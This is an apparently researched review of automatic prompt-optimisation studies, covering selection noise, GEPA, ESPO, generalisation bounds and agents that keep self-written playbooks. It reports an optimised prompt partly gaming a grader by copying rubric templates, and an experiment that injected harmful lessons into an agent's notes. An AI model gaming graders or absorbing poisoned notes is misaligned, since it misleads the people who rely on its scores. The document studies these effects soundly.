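An optimiser picks the prompt with the highest score, which tends to be one that was lucky. The size of this effect is easy to estimate if quality and luck are independent and both follow normal distributions (bell curves). The best of 16 draws then lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. In the example, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.0042 + 0.0004), or 6.8 points, so the winner appears about 12 points better than the average prompt. Quality accounts for only 0.0004/0.0046, or about 9%, of the variance in scores, so the winner is really about 1 point better.

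| Answers per prompt | Standard deviation of the noise | Apparent lead of the best of 16 | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 points | 12.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 625 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

As the measurement improves, the chosen prompt's apparent lead shrinks and its true lead grows, so a very large lead on a small selection set is a reason for suspicion.

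A fresh held-out test removes the illusion. The search favoured prompts that were lucky on the selection answers, but luck on new answers is independent of that choice and averages zero. In the example, the winner's expected lead on a fresh test is 1 point. A single test can still be far off, since 60 new answers add 6.5 points of noise. If a developer tries five winners on the held-out test and keeps the best, the test becomes another selection set.

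*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) traces the same reasoning to a formula from animal breeding and tests it on models that rewrite their own instructions. The experiments used small Qwen models, mostly from 2024, and checked the instructions on 600 held-out items. When a loop judged every rewrite on the same 16 items, the final instruction's score on those items exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The scores were inflated partly because real improvements were rare. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites beat the version they replaced. Estimates from the normal approximation were somewhat too high when an occasional rewrite was catastrophic.

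Established optimisers have the same problem. Gains measured on 16 validation items were too high by as much as 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but over whole runs these did no better than accepting anything that scored higher. Checking the result afterwards on unused items seems more dependable than trying to keep luck from affecting the search.

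Sometimes the best prompt's gain is smaller than luck alone would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 alternative prompts for detecting toxic comments, using Gemma 3 12B. The comments fell into eight groups according to the identity they mention, and each prompt's score was its result on the group where it did worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points over the original. If none of the 36 had been any better than the original, the best would still have gained 2.7 points on average by chance. On another of their benchmarks, for detecting whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain exceeded what chance would produce, so the comparison with chance does not rule out every gain.

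The calculation by Gao and colleagues treats the questions as fixed, but a firm wants to know how a prompt will do on future questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from random answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a prompt succeeds 90% of the time on half of all possible questions and 10% of the time on the rest. In a random sample of 30 questions with two answers each, the total noise has a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points. Repeating the same 30 questions could not bring it below 7.3, because the sample may contain too many easy ones. A paired comparison, which subtracts one prompt's results from the other's question by question, cancels much of the data noise if the old and new prompts tend to fail on the same questions.

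### Instruction following and competition mathematics

Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from 2025, to write prompts for a second copy that stayed unchanged. The reward for each prompt was the second copy's accuracy. The reward rose steadily on IFBench, the test of obeying exact instructions, but didn't rise on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. GEPA also improved results on IFBench but not on AIME.

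To find out why, they took 16 prompts for each benchmark and, with each prompt, collected 128 answers to every training question (61,440 in total for AIME). The true differences between prompts were much larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller than the noise on AIME. They then optimised prompts for ten AIME questions, one question at a time, and the reward rose most on the questions where the choice of prompt made the most difference.

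So accuracy on some AIME questions did depend on the prompt, yet training on all 30 together produced no improvement, because different questions favour different prompts. If prompt A succeeds on 70% of attempts at one question and 30% at another, and prompt B does the reverse, both average 50% and the difference between them disappears. Adding questions reduced the true differences between prompts on both benchmarks. It also reduced the noise, because there were more answers to average. On IFBench both fell at about the same rate, but on AIME the true differences fell faster than the noise.

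Gao and colleagues conclude that IFBench is homogeneous, meaning that a prompt that helps with one question tends to help with others. That may be a little strong. With a fixed number of answers per question, the ratio should stay level if a prompt's effects on different questions are unrelated, and rise if they tend to be similar. A falling ratio, as on AIME, means that prompts that help with some questions tend to hurt performance on others.

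The proposed remedy, p1, trains on fewer questions. It measures how much each possible pair of questions separates the candidate prompts, subtracts the part due to noise, and keeps the pair with the most remaining signal. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on test questions not used in training.

| Benchmark | Training questions | Gain on the training questions | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
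| AIME | None (starting prompt) | – | 47.0% |
| | All 30 | 0 points | 47.2% |
| | Four chosen | 4 points | 48.2% |
| | Two chosen | 21 points | 54.0% |
| | One chosen | 7 points | 47.8% |
| IFBench | None (starting prompt) | – | 35.0% |
| | All 64 | 15 points | 39.5% |
| | 16 chosen | 18 points | 37.4% |
| | Four chosen | 25 points | 35.7% |
| | One chosen | 38 points | 35.4% |

The AIME gain is unlikely to be luck. The prompt trained on two questions also raised the score on the 2026 AIME from 54.4% to 62.2%, and it improved a larger model from the same family. But training on two questions doesn't always work this well. Another highly ranked pair gained only 3 points on the 2025 test, and with the smaller Qwen3 1.7B the best pair gained 1.4. On IFBench, selecting questions was harmful because the prompts overfit. As the training set shrank, the training gain grew from 15 points to 38 while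 the test gain almost vanished. Gao and colleagues say they don't yet know when success on a chosen subset will carry over to the full range of tasks.

The successful p1 prompt asks the model to think aloud without tidying up and to include "dead ends, alternative approaches, confusion, doubts". GEPA's prompt instead contains a worked solution to one geometry problem and ends by requiring that the final answer be 23. It scored 46.9%, almost the same as the starting prompt, so the model presumably ignored that requirement most of the time.

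### GEPA's own gain on AIME

GEPA failed in these experiments, which seems to contradict the original GEPA results, where AIME scores rose on both models. Both sets of experiments tested on the 30 questions from the 2025 competition, but they differed in many other ways.

| | Agrawal and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1 Mini, Qwen3 8B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen3 1.7B |
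| Questions for feedback and selection | 45 and 45, from 2022–2024 | 15 and 15, from 2024 |
| Answers per test question | 5 | 64 |
| Scores before and after GEPA | 49.3% to 59.3%; 27.3% to 32.0% | 47.0% to 46.9%; 35.6% to 34.2% |

Each model answered 30 questions five times, so the 10-point gain on GPT-4.1 Mini is 15 more correct answers out of 150, and the gain on Qwen3 8B is seven. Random variation in the answers alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard deviation of up to 5.8 points, and probably less, because a model is likely to solve some questions every time and others never. The seven extra answers could easily be luck. The 15 probably aren't, but some doubt remains because the result comes from one run on one year's questions.

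The size of the selection sets may also matter. One answer to each of 15 questions gives a score with up to 13 points of noise, compared with 7.5 for 45 questions, so GEPA was less likely to identify a better prompt in the later experiments. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Gao and colleagues also ran GEPA on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 28 selection questions and the two specially chosen questions as feedback, and it scored 46.7%. GPT-4.1 Mini may be more sensitive to the prompt on these problems. To find out, someone would have to run GEPA on both sets of models with the same questions and many answers per question.

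### ESPO: choosing by repeated votes

If luck decides which prompt wins, an optimiser could try to choose more carefully. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, a paper from Amazon Web Services, describe a method with three phases:

1. **Diagnose.** A model reads every error on the training examples and sorts them into three to seven patterns. In a set of tweets, one pattern consisted of factual sports reports that the system had marked as positive because of words like "wins".
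2. **Propose.** The model revises the prompt in four ways: fixing the causes of errors, shortening the text, softening rules that apply too often, and adding facts. Two further rounds combine and refine the best versions, with at most ten kept.
3. **Select.** The optimiser has results for each candidate on 30 validation cases. It draws 30 cases from these at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all, and notes which candidate does best. It repeats this 20 times and keeps the candidate with the most wins. The shorter prompt wins a tie.

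Statisticians call this kind of redrawing a bootstrap. A candidate whose lead depends on two or three cases will lose whenever the draw omits them, while one whose lead is spread over more cases keeps winning. But redrawing adds no new information, so if the 30 cases are unrepresentative, every sample drawn from them will be too.

On seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, ESPO averaged 74.7% and GEPA 70.9%, and ESPO's prompts were 47% shorter. Both started from deliberately bad prompts that scored 31.1% on average, such as an instruction to refuse to answer. When they started from competent prompts that averaged 62.6%, ESPO reached 75.9% and GEPA 71.1%. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) later tested methods including ESPO and found no statistically significant gain from structured search on strong reasoning models.

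It is less clear that ESPO is better because of the voting, since the ablations are stronger evidence that the complete method works than of why it works. On the tweet benchmark, adding only the vote to GEPA raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and adding only the four kinds of proposal lowered it by 1.2. Liu and colleagues take the drop as support for their theory that more candidates do harm without careful selection. But adding the proposals and the vote together still lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, and the proposals without the vote raised it by 1.5 points across all seven benchmarks. In the complete method, replacing the 20 draws with one changed accuracy on tweets from 74.8% to 73.8%, a difference of five tweets out of 500, which is well within the margin of error.

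The theory has a similar weakness. Let B be the number of draws and p₁ the probability that the truly best candidate wins any one of them. If p₁ is above one half, the probability of choosing wrongly is at most exp(−2B(p₁ − ½)²). With p₁ = 0.7, this upper limit is 20% for 20 draws and 9% for 30. More draws help only if p₁ is above one half. When the 30 cases happen to favour a worse prompt, p₁ falls below one half and extra draws reinforce the mistake. Liu and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the best candidate leads the next by more than one standard deviation of the validation noise, which is about 8 points for 30 cases at 75% accuracy. They call the theorem an explanatory framework, not a tight guarantee. It also assumes that the four kinds of proposal are independent, though the same model writes them all.

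### Guarantees for new cases

A different branch of theory puts an upper limit on how often a finished prompt will fail on cases it has never met. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use a type of limit called a PAC-Bayes bound. For a single prompt, its standard form is:

true error ≤ measured error + √[(−ln P + ln(m/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of scored cases, and δ is the probability that the limit fails, which the user chooses. P is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's exact wording before the search has seen the scores. A search through enough strange wordings will eventually find one that fits the sample by accident, so the formula allows a larger margin for unlikely wordings than for short, natural ones. Telling the model what the task is first can make a sensible prompt more probable and so tighten the limit.

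They tested this on online comments labelled for hate speech, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and a refined version of the formula. A search that minimised the formula's limit on the error rate led to the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which got 13.1% of the training comments and 11.2% of the test comments wrong. Its limit was 46.8%. A search for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt, which got 8.7% of the training comments and 14.1% of the test comments wrong. Its limit was 163%, or 95% after adjusting for the smaller number of comments used to score it. The pattern fits the theory, but the confidence intervals of all the test results overlap, so the experiment doesn't prove that the shorter prompt is better.

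A guarantee that errors will stay below 47% when the real rate is 11% is of little use to a business. Madras and colleagues agree that the limit is too high to be useful, but point out that many earlier limits exceeded 100% and that theirs needed only 150 to 300 examples. Most firms will get a much tighter estimate by testing on a few hundred fresh cases and calculating an ordinary confidence interval.

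Both approaches assume that future cases are drawn independently from the same source as the tested ones. This is roughly true of the email assistant's customers in a normal month, but not in the week of a first product recall, when hundreds of related messages arrive about something absent from the sample. No formula based on old emails can cover that week. The guarantee also applies only to average error under the same grader, so it doesn't protect against a rare mistake that does far more harm than the others.

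A gain measured on one model also may not carry over to another. Marchenko and Somov found four optimised prompts that produced statistically significant gains for Gemma 3 12B on the group it had originally handled worst. They ran these prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the original prompt. None of the gains held up on either model, and two of the prompts did significantly worse than the original on at least one of them. Prompts do sometimes carry over, as GEPA's did on average from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini. But a firm that changes its model needs to repeat the comparison before it relies on the old result.

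## Re-tests that compare the rewritten prompt with the original

Luck inflates an optimiser's best score, and that score doesn't show how the original prompt would have done on the same tasks. Testing both prompts on the same set of new tasks avoids both problems.

The two measures can differ greatly. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested a deliberately simple optimiser. Like Automatic Prompt Engineer, it only proposes prompts from examples and keeps the best. The scores are percentages.

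| Benchmark and model | Best score during the search | Same prompt on test tasks | Original prompt on test tasks | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 96.7 | 51.5 | 48.1 | 3.4 points |
| IFBench, Qwen3 8B | 88.3 | 43.9 | 38.6 | 5.3 points |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 80.0 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 8.0 points |
| AIME, Qwen3 8B | 66.7 | 55.3 | 47.3 | 8.0 points |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 96.7% for a prompt that improved on the original by about 3 points. (Luck isn't the only cause on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar kinds of constraint.)

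The two prompts should also run on the same day, because providers change the models behind their services. Yang and Li ran one prompt on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it scored 87.3%. Two days later the same prompt scored 65.0%, apparently because of a change on the provider's side. They also found that a commercial gateway sent requests meant for gpt-6 to a different model during an outage. Anyone who had tested the old prompt before such a change and the new one after it would have attributed the difference in scores to the wording.

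### Compile as Hypothesis

In November 2026, Yang and Li compared rewritten prompts with the originals, using four optimisers on eight tasks, though not in every combination. Two of the optimisers were GEPA and ESPO. The other two were their own, and treat a prompt as a set of separate parts (role, constraints, worked examples, output format and so on) that can be swapped for alternatives. One picks the swaps at random, and the other uses a profile of the model's strengths. The tasks were financial analysis, contract extraction, a maths task and five public benchmarks. Most runs used qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, and some used gpt-6.

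Structured search produced no statistically significant gain on these models. The table gives average scores out of 100 for qwen3.8-flash on the three tasks that Yang and Li designed.

| Task | Original prompt | Hand-written prompt | Search starting from the original | Search starting from a rule-based rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 66.7 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 30.9 |
| Contract extraction | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 70.4 |
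| Maths | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 77.7 |

GEPA did no better on the financial task, where it gained 0.2 points over the original on the same day.

The low averages in the last column combine runs with very different scores. The 30.9 is the average of five runs that differed only in their random seed. Three ended at 13 or 14, close to the lowest score the grader gives, and the other two at about 57, still 10 points below the original. On contracts, two runs scored 98 and 96 and the third scored 17. All these runs began from a prompt that fixed rules had already altered to suit the model's profile, and the search couldn't fully repair the damage. The runs that collapsed built their prompts from the same fixed parts that Yang and Li credit for the stability of their other runs. The difference was the starting point, as all 12 runs that began from the original prompt stayed close to its score.

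Comparing a prompt with a collapsed run also exaggerates how much the prompt helps. Yang and Li used a prompt tuned on maths, unchanged, on a contract task, where it scored 97.8. That was 79 points higher than a fresh search on the contract task, which had collapsed, but only 0.1 points higher than the original contract prompt, which scored 97.7.

The samples were small. Unless Yang and Li state otherwise, each experiment used five cases for development, eight for validation and 20 held-out cases for the final score. If each case is scored right or wrong, a new prompt has to fix six of the 20 and break none, a gain of 30 points, for the result to be significant on the usual paired test. Graded scores are more sensitive, but they could still miss a real gain of a few points. Yang and Li treat differences within about one point as noise, based on running the same prompt repeatedly on the same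 cases, but this doesn't account for chance in which 20 cases they drew. Some tasks also left no room for improvement, such as AIME, where the model solved all 60 problems. The small samples don't explain the collapses, however, because a fall of 50 points is much too large to be due to chance.

### Three kinds of room for improvement

Yang and Li's explanation is that rewording can remove only some of the obstacles to a higher score. They distinguish missing knowledge, too little space for the output, and format or protocol errors.

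Their example of missing knowledge is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. They chose 90 problems that the model got right only about 10% of the time, to leave room for improvement. GEPA's rewrites added real subject knowledge, including conventions for writing molecules as text, but the model solved only two or three of 30 held-out problems with each of the six versions of the prompt, including the original. That sample is too small to prove much. A further round with 100 problems also found no significant difference, and on 190 GPQA-Diamond questions GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a rewrite. A rule learned from one chemistry question rarely helps with the next, so a firm whose model lacks subject knowledge needs a better model or a reference source that the model can search.

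To test the effect of output space, Yang and Li limited replies to 150 tokens. The score fell to 15 out of 100, and none of the methods could raise it. If the answer doesn't fit, no prompt can substitute for raising the limit, which is a change to one setting.

Format errors occur when the model can do the task but returns the result in a form that the grader or the next program can't use. The clearest example is in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six optimisers on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, running each combination three times. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the plain starting prompt. But on one task, HelpSteer2, all six methods improved the average score, the best from 68.0 to 74.8. HelpSteer2 requires the model to assess answers against a rubric and return the result as JSON, a structured data format. Haiku can do this, but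 it writes ordinary prose unless the prompt specifies JSON. The other three tasks accept prose, and the best gain on any of them was 1.1 points.

The same task left much less room for improvement with another model, Amazon's Nova Lite. Only one of the six methods raised its score on HelpSteer2, by 2.1 points. So a firm can't tell from the task alone whether format is the problem.

### The exception on gpt-6

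GEPA produced one large gain on a strong model, on the financial task with gpt-6. Yang and Li's abstract gives the gain as 0.14, or 14 points out of 100, but in the main text the new prompt scores 89.1 and the original 70.4, a difference of 19 points. The smaller figure comes from a re-test reported in an appendix, where the finished prompt scored 84.4, or 14.0 points above the original. They don't explain why the same prompt scored 4.7 points lower when re-tested, which is more than the 2.8 points of drift they measured between days. The 14-point figure is the better one to quote because their breakdown of the gain uses it, but neither figure is precise.

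Part of the gain came from GEPA working out how the grader awards marks, which it could do because the comments on each failure included a separate result for each part of the grade. The finished prompt had a section of style rules that required the summary to follow two templates taken from the scoring criteria and to use prescribed names for the metrics. The section also included a warning that violations would score zero.

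When Yang and Li removed that section, the score fell from 84.4 to 80.9. They attribute those 3.5 points to gaming the grader and the remaining 10.5 points of the gain to better instructions, such as a clearer order of calculation and explanations of accounting terms. So most of the gain was probably real, but the split is rough. The format part of the grade was perfect with and without the section, so the loss came entirely from the part that measures accuracy, and some of it may be due to losing useful guidance.

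Reconstructing the rubric is useful only if the firm wants what the grader rewards, which here is a summary in that template.

The gain did not appear with qwen3.8-flash. Yang and Li ran ESPO on gpt-6 with a rule for rejecting doubtful rewrites. ESPO kept none of its candidate rewrites and scored 70.2. The exception therefore depends on both the model and the method, and finding out why would take more runs.

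### A test before deployment

Yang and Li also built AutoAPC-Select, a rule for choosing which prompt to use. It takes the prompt with the highest validation score, prefers the simpler one if two are within 0.7 points, and rejects any rewrite that fails a paired test against the original. In seven trials, it made the best possible choice five times and screened out both collapsed prompts. Noise in the small validation sets led to an error that lowered the score by about 2 points.

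On a larger set of 77 decisions, this kind of gating did worse than choosing the prompt with the highest validation score. The simple rule won 47 times and the gate 37 (the total exceeds 77, presumably because ties count for both). The gate lost mostly by returning to the original prompt when a rewrite was better, often in creative writing. Rewritten prompts therefore did often beat the original on open-ended work, which qualifies the paper's main result. The gate's weaker performance also fits Hu and Tang's finding that stricter acceptance rules brought no overall benefit. Keeping the original among the candidates seems to be the essential protection, and a firm can build its other release checks on that.

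### Which edits go with gains and losses

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied individual edits instead of finished prompts. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy runs, using 11 benchmarks and five models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and recorded how accuracy changed within each pair. For each type of edit, they compared pairs that included it with pairs that didn't, weighting them so that the two groups had similar starting prompts, models and room for improvement. Four associations between a type of edit and a change in accuracy remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

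| What the edit added | Kind of task | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General reminders, such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Maths | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Redundant or irrelevant information | Working through a sequence | −6.0 points |
| Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | Working through a sequence | +6.2 points |

Asking for brevity plausibly hurts on logic puzzles because it discourages the model from writing out the steps. But the study is observational. An optimiser may add reminders mainly when a prompt is already doing badly, and it usually changes several things at once. The maths result also comes mostly from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. Both results for sequences rest on a single task, joining the last letters of words. Another 17,708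 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA showed some similar patterns in simpler features such as word count, but Gong and Wen didn't repeat the full analysis on them.

Asking for worked steps in maths is still worth trying, despite the results in the table. In a small check, Gong and Wen added a structured request for step-by-step reasoning to 25 GSM8K questions, and an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 28% to 60%.

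### Why wrong answer keys did little harm

TextGrad and similar methods borrow an idea from neural network training. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust a network's weights to reduce its error, and a "textual gradient" is written criticism that is supposed to do the same for a prompt. If the comparison holds, criticism based on wrong answers should push the prompt in the wrong direction.

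In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (December 2025), Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested automatic prompt optimization with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, Web of Lies (puzzles about liars and truth-tellers), and arithmetic with invented operators. In some trials they replaced the correct answers in the training set with wrong ones. The finished prompts did not score significantly worse on the test questions. After ten training passes through the same 30 questions, the prompts had neither overfitted nor learned the wrong answers.

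Each setting had 30 trials in which every rewrite replaced the last, which gave about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. The versions that checked rewrites on validation questions had only five trials and a 12% chance, so the lack of a difference there is weak evidence that no effect exists. Answers did matter on Web of Lies, where leaving them out altogether lowered scores in the 30-trial settings.

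Melcer and colleagues think that optimisation mostly adds general advice, such as to reason in steps or to answer concisely to stay within a length limit, and rarely draws on any particular question. This agrees with Yang and Li's typology, except that asking for shorter answers can help when the output limit is only slightly too tight.

One of their best prompts came from wrong feedback. In Web of Lies, the right answer is occasionally "unknown", because the clues don't settle whether somebody is lying. A model acting as critic wrongly described one such puzzle as having a definite solution. The rewritten prompt then told the solver never to accept "unknown" prematurely, since the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That claim is false, but accuracy rose because the solver had been answering "unknown" too often.

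### A comparison across subjects

Showing the model some examples is another alternative to rewriting its instructions. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (October 2026), Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht compared the options on six datasets covering maths, logic, common sense, reading and fact-checking. They used 200 test questions from each and ran everything on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

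| Method | Average accuracy, depending on how many examples were available |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 74.5% |
| Automatically rewritten prompt | 74.0–74.3% |
| 100 to 300 fixed examples in every prompt | 76.9–77.8% |
| Five examples chosen to resemble each question | 75.8–78.3% |

The model answered three to six fewer of the 1,200 questions correctly with the rewritten prompts than with the originals, which is no real difference. Krazius and colleagues tested for significance only between the best and second-best methods on each dataset and found no significant differences, so the evidence that examples help more is suggestive at most. Their optimiser stopped after three rounds, and the same small model wrote the prompts and answered the questions. The original prompts already specified the form of the answer, which removed the kind of error that rewriting fixes most easily.

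### Where rewriting still pays

Weaker models have more to gain from rewriting, at least when a prompt contains many requirements. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined up to 20 instructions in one prompt, such as a word limit, a title and a required phrase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote the list once, grouping related instructions and stating which took priority if they conflicted. With 8 to 20 instructions, the share of instructions that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11.0 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 3.3 points, and Sonnet 4.6 lost 1.2, which was not statistically significant. Selection can't have inflated these figures, because there was only one rewrite and no choosing among candidates.

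They then tested nine models from three companies with 20 instructions, and models with higher original scores generally gained less from the rewrite (a rank correlation of −0.85). Part of that correlation is a statistical artifact, because an unluckily low original score makes the gain look bigger. GPT-5.5 still gained 4 points. Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini missed about two-thirds of 20 instructions, some of which were impossible to satisfy together.

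Weaker models don't always benefit from a rewritten prompt, though. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the cheaper Nova Lite benefited less often than Haiku, and 14 of its 24 average scores were lower than with the plain prompt.

Badly specified tasks leave the most room for improvement, even on strong models. Liu and colleagues tested deliberately bad prompts, including one that told the model to refuse to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.6% on PUPA with that prompt, and ESPO raised the score to 60.0%. A person would have spotted the fault immediately, so the result is better evidence that an optimiser can repair a broken prompt than that a firm needs an optimiser. Liu and colleagues say that well-tuned starting prompts leave little room for improvement, and that competing optimisers then score within 1 or 2 points of each other.

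Rewriting prompts produces both larger gains and larger losses in systems with several steps or agents. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, adapted GEPA to teams of agents and compared the optimised prompts with the originals on nine tasks. Averaged over different ways of organising the team, scores improved on seven of the nine, including a 10-point gain on APPS, a set of programming problems. Results for individual set-ups ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16, and optimisation became harder as teams grew. Zhang and colleagues found that in simple chains of two agents, the best prompt for one didn't depend on the other's prompt, so a developer can tune each separately. That may not hold for larger teams or agents that pass work back and forth.

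Chen's audit also found that the optimisers improved scores on older and smaller models. Averaged over six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini from 50.2% to 61.1%, and the plain generate-and-select method reached the same average with fewer than half the rollouts. On Qwen3 8B they scored 62.5% and 62.1%, up from 51.1%. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA scored 65.0%, while the plain method scored 59.0%, or 63.7% with six times its usual budget. These were single runs, so small differences between the methods may be noise, but the gains of about 11 points over the original prompt are less likely to be.

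Before paying for a full search, a firm can check cheaply whether its prompt has room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a model write 10 to 20 candidate prompts, trying them on 20 held-out questions, and continuing only if the best beats the original by more than 2 points. They estimate that this costs about $5 and takes ten minutes, and the test distinguished the one task where they succeeded from the three where they failed. But with so few questions, a prompt can gain that lead by luck, so one that passes still needs to be compared with the original on new questions.

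## Experiments on agents that write their own notes and skill files

A prompt optimiser compares each new prompt with the old one before keeping it. Agents that save lessons from their own work often skip that comparison, so a wrong lesson can stay in use for a long time. In some experiments on such agents, self-written notes or skill files raised success rates by more than 20 points, while in others the agent did worse than with no notes.

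### How ACE builds its notes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, introduced ACE, a method that keeps an agent's notes as a list of short entries, which they call a playbook. The same language model takes three roles in turn, and ordinary code does the filing:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the current playbook in its prompt, and marks which entries helped and which misled it.
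2. The Reflector reads the trace and draws lessons from what worked and what failed. In the experiments it could revise its lessons up to five times.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few compact entries. Each holds one strategy, one fact about the subject or one common mistake.
4. Code adds the new entries under their own identifiers and updates the counts of how often each existing entry helped or harmed. It also removes entries that nearly duplicate others.

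If the email assistant used ACE, one entry might read "If a former customer asks for money back, choose billing", with a record that the entry had helped twelve times and misled the assistant once.

ACE can build the playbook from training tasks before release or add to it during use. In the second case, the agent answers each task before learning from it, so a lesson from a task can't raise the score on that task. The table gives results in per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025. Each AppWorld figure is the average of the share of tasks the agent completed and the share of scenarios in which it completed every version of the task.

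| Method | AppWorld (phone-app tasks) | Two finance benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| GEPA, with correct answers | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE before release, with correct answers | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE before release, without answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet during use, without answers | 51.9 | 65.4 |
| ACE during use, without answers | 59.5 | 72.9 |

The average gains in the paper's abstract, 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on finance, are percentage-point leads over rival methods, including GEPA and Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which a model keeps rewriting its own notes. When ACE had correct answers to learn from, it scored 17.0 points higher on AppWorld and 12.8 points higher on finance than the same model without notes.

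The gains also appeared with a stronger model, GPT-5.1, whose average on AppWorld's normal-difficulty tests rose from 54.2% to 65.8% when it kept notes during use. The size of ACE's lead over GEPA is less certain, because the lead was only about two points in Yuan and Qian's comparison.

A long playbook also makes each task more expensive. Building the AppWorld playbook took about a fifth of the input tokens that GEPA used, but the finished playbook more than doubled the input per task, from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, which cut the input cost by 83% in a test with GPT-5.1.

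### Brevity bias and context collapse

Zhang and colleagues designed ACE to avoid two problems. They call the first brevity bias, the tendency of repeated rewriting to produce short, generic instructions. In earlier work on writing software tests, optimisers kept producing near-identical prompts such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". These prompts leave out any detail about the particular software or the mistakes a model tends to make with it.

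Context collapse is more sudden. Zhang and colleagues observed it while running Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, where the model rewrote all its notes after every task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes. This single case shows that collapse can happen, but not how often.

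Itemised edits prevent this because the Curator writes only the new entries, and code copies everything else unchanged. If the Curator's output is too short, the playbook gains a poor entry but keeps the other 18,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by running ACE with and without itemised edits on AppWorld's normal-difficulty tests. The average gain was 3.6 points with full rewrites and 17.0 with itemised edits. Removing both the separate Reflector and the repeated passes through the training tasks had a smaller effect, lowering the score across all the AppWorld tests by 4.3 points.

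Itemised edits preserve wrong entries as reliably as right ones, though. They make it easier for a person to find and remove a wrong entry, which is useful for business controls, but a person or a system still has to notice the error.

### When nothing shows whether the agent was right

On AppWorld, ACE did almost as well without the correct answers as with them. The agent writes code to operate the apps, and if the code fails, it gets an error message that the Reflector can learn from.

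When ACE kept notes during use without the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on the finance benchmark FiNER but rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on Formula, another finance benchmark. FiNER requires the model to label items in company filings with one of 139 categories, and a wrong label produces no error message. Formula consists of financial calculations. Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered the scores on both. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to misleading signals that enter the notes and affect later answers.

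GPT-5.1 gained 1.7 points on FiNER without the correct answers, so a stronger model may draw sounder lessons from its own work. It gained 7.5 points when it had the answers and built the playbook before release.

Occasional bad lessons did limited damage. In another FiNER experiment, the researchers replaced the Reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to write harmful lessons. Accuracy was 78.3% with the normal method, 76.1% with a harmful lesson at every fifth step, and 66.7% with one at every step. When the harmful lessons were only occasional, the other lessons probably outweighed them. An agent that misunderstands its task is closer to the every-step case, because it would make the same mistake repeatedly.

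### SkillsBench and files written in advance

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much skill files help. The 2026 version of the benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, and a test program for each task passes or fails the result. They ran each of 18 combinations of model and harness on every task three times with skill files and three times without.

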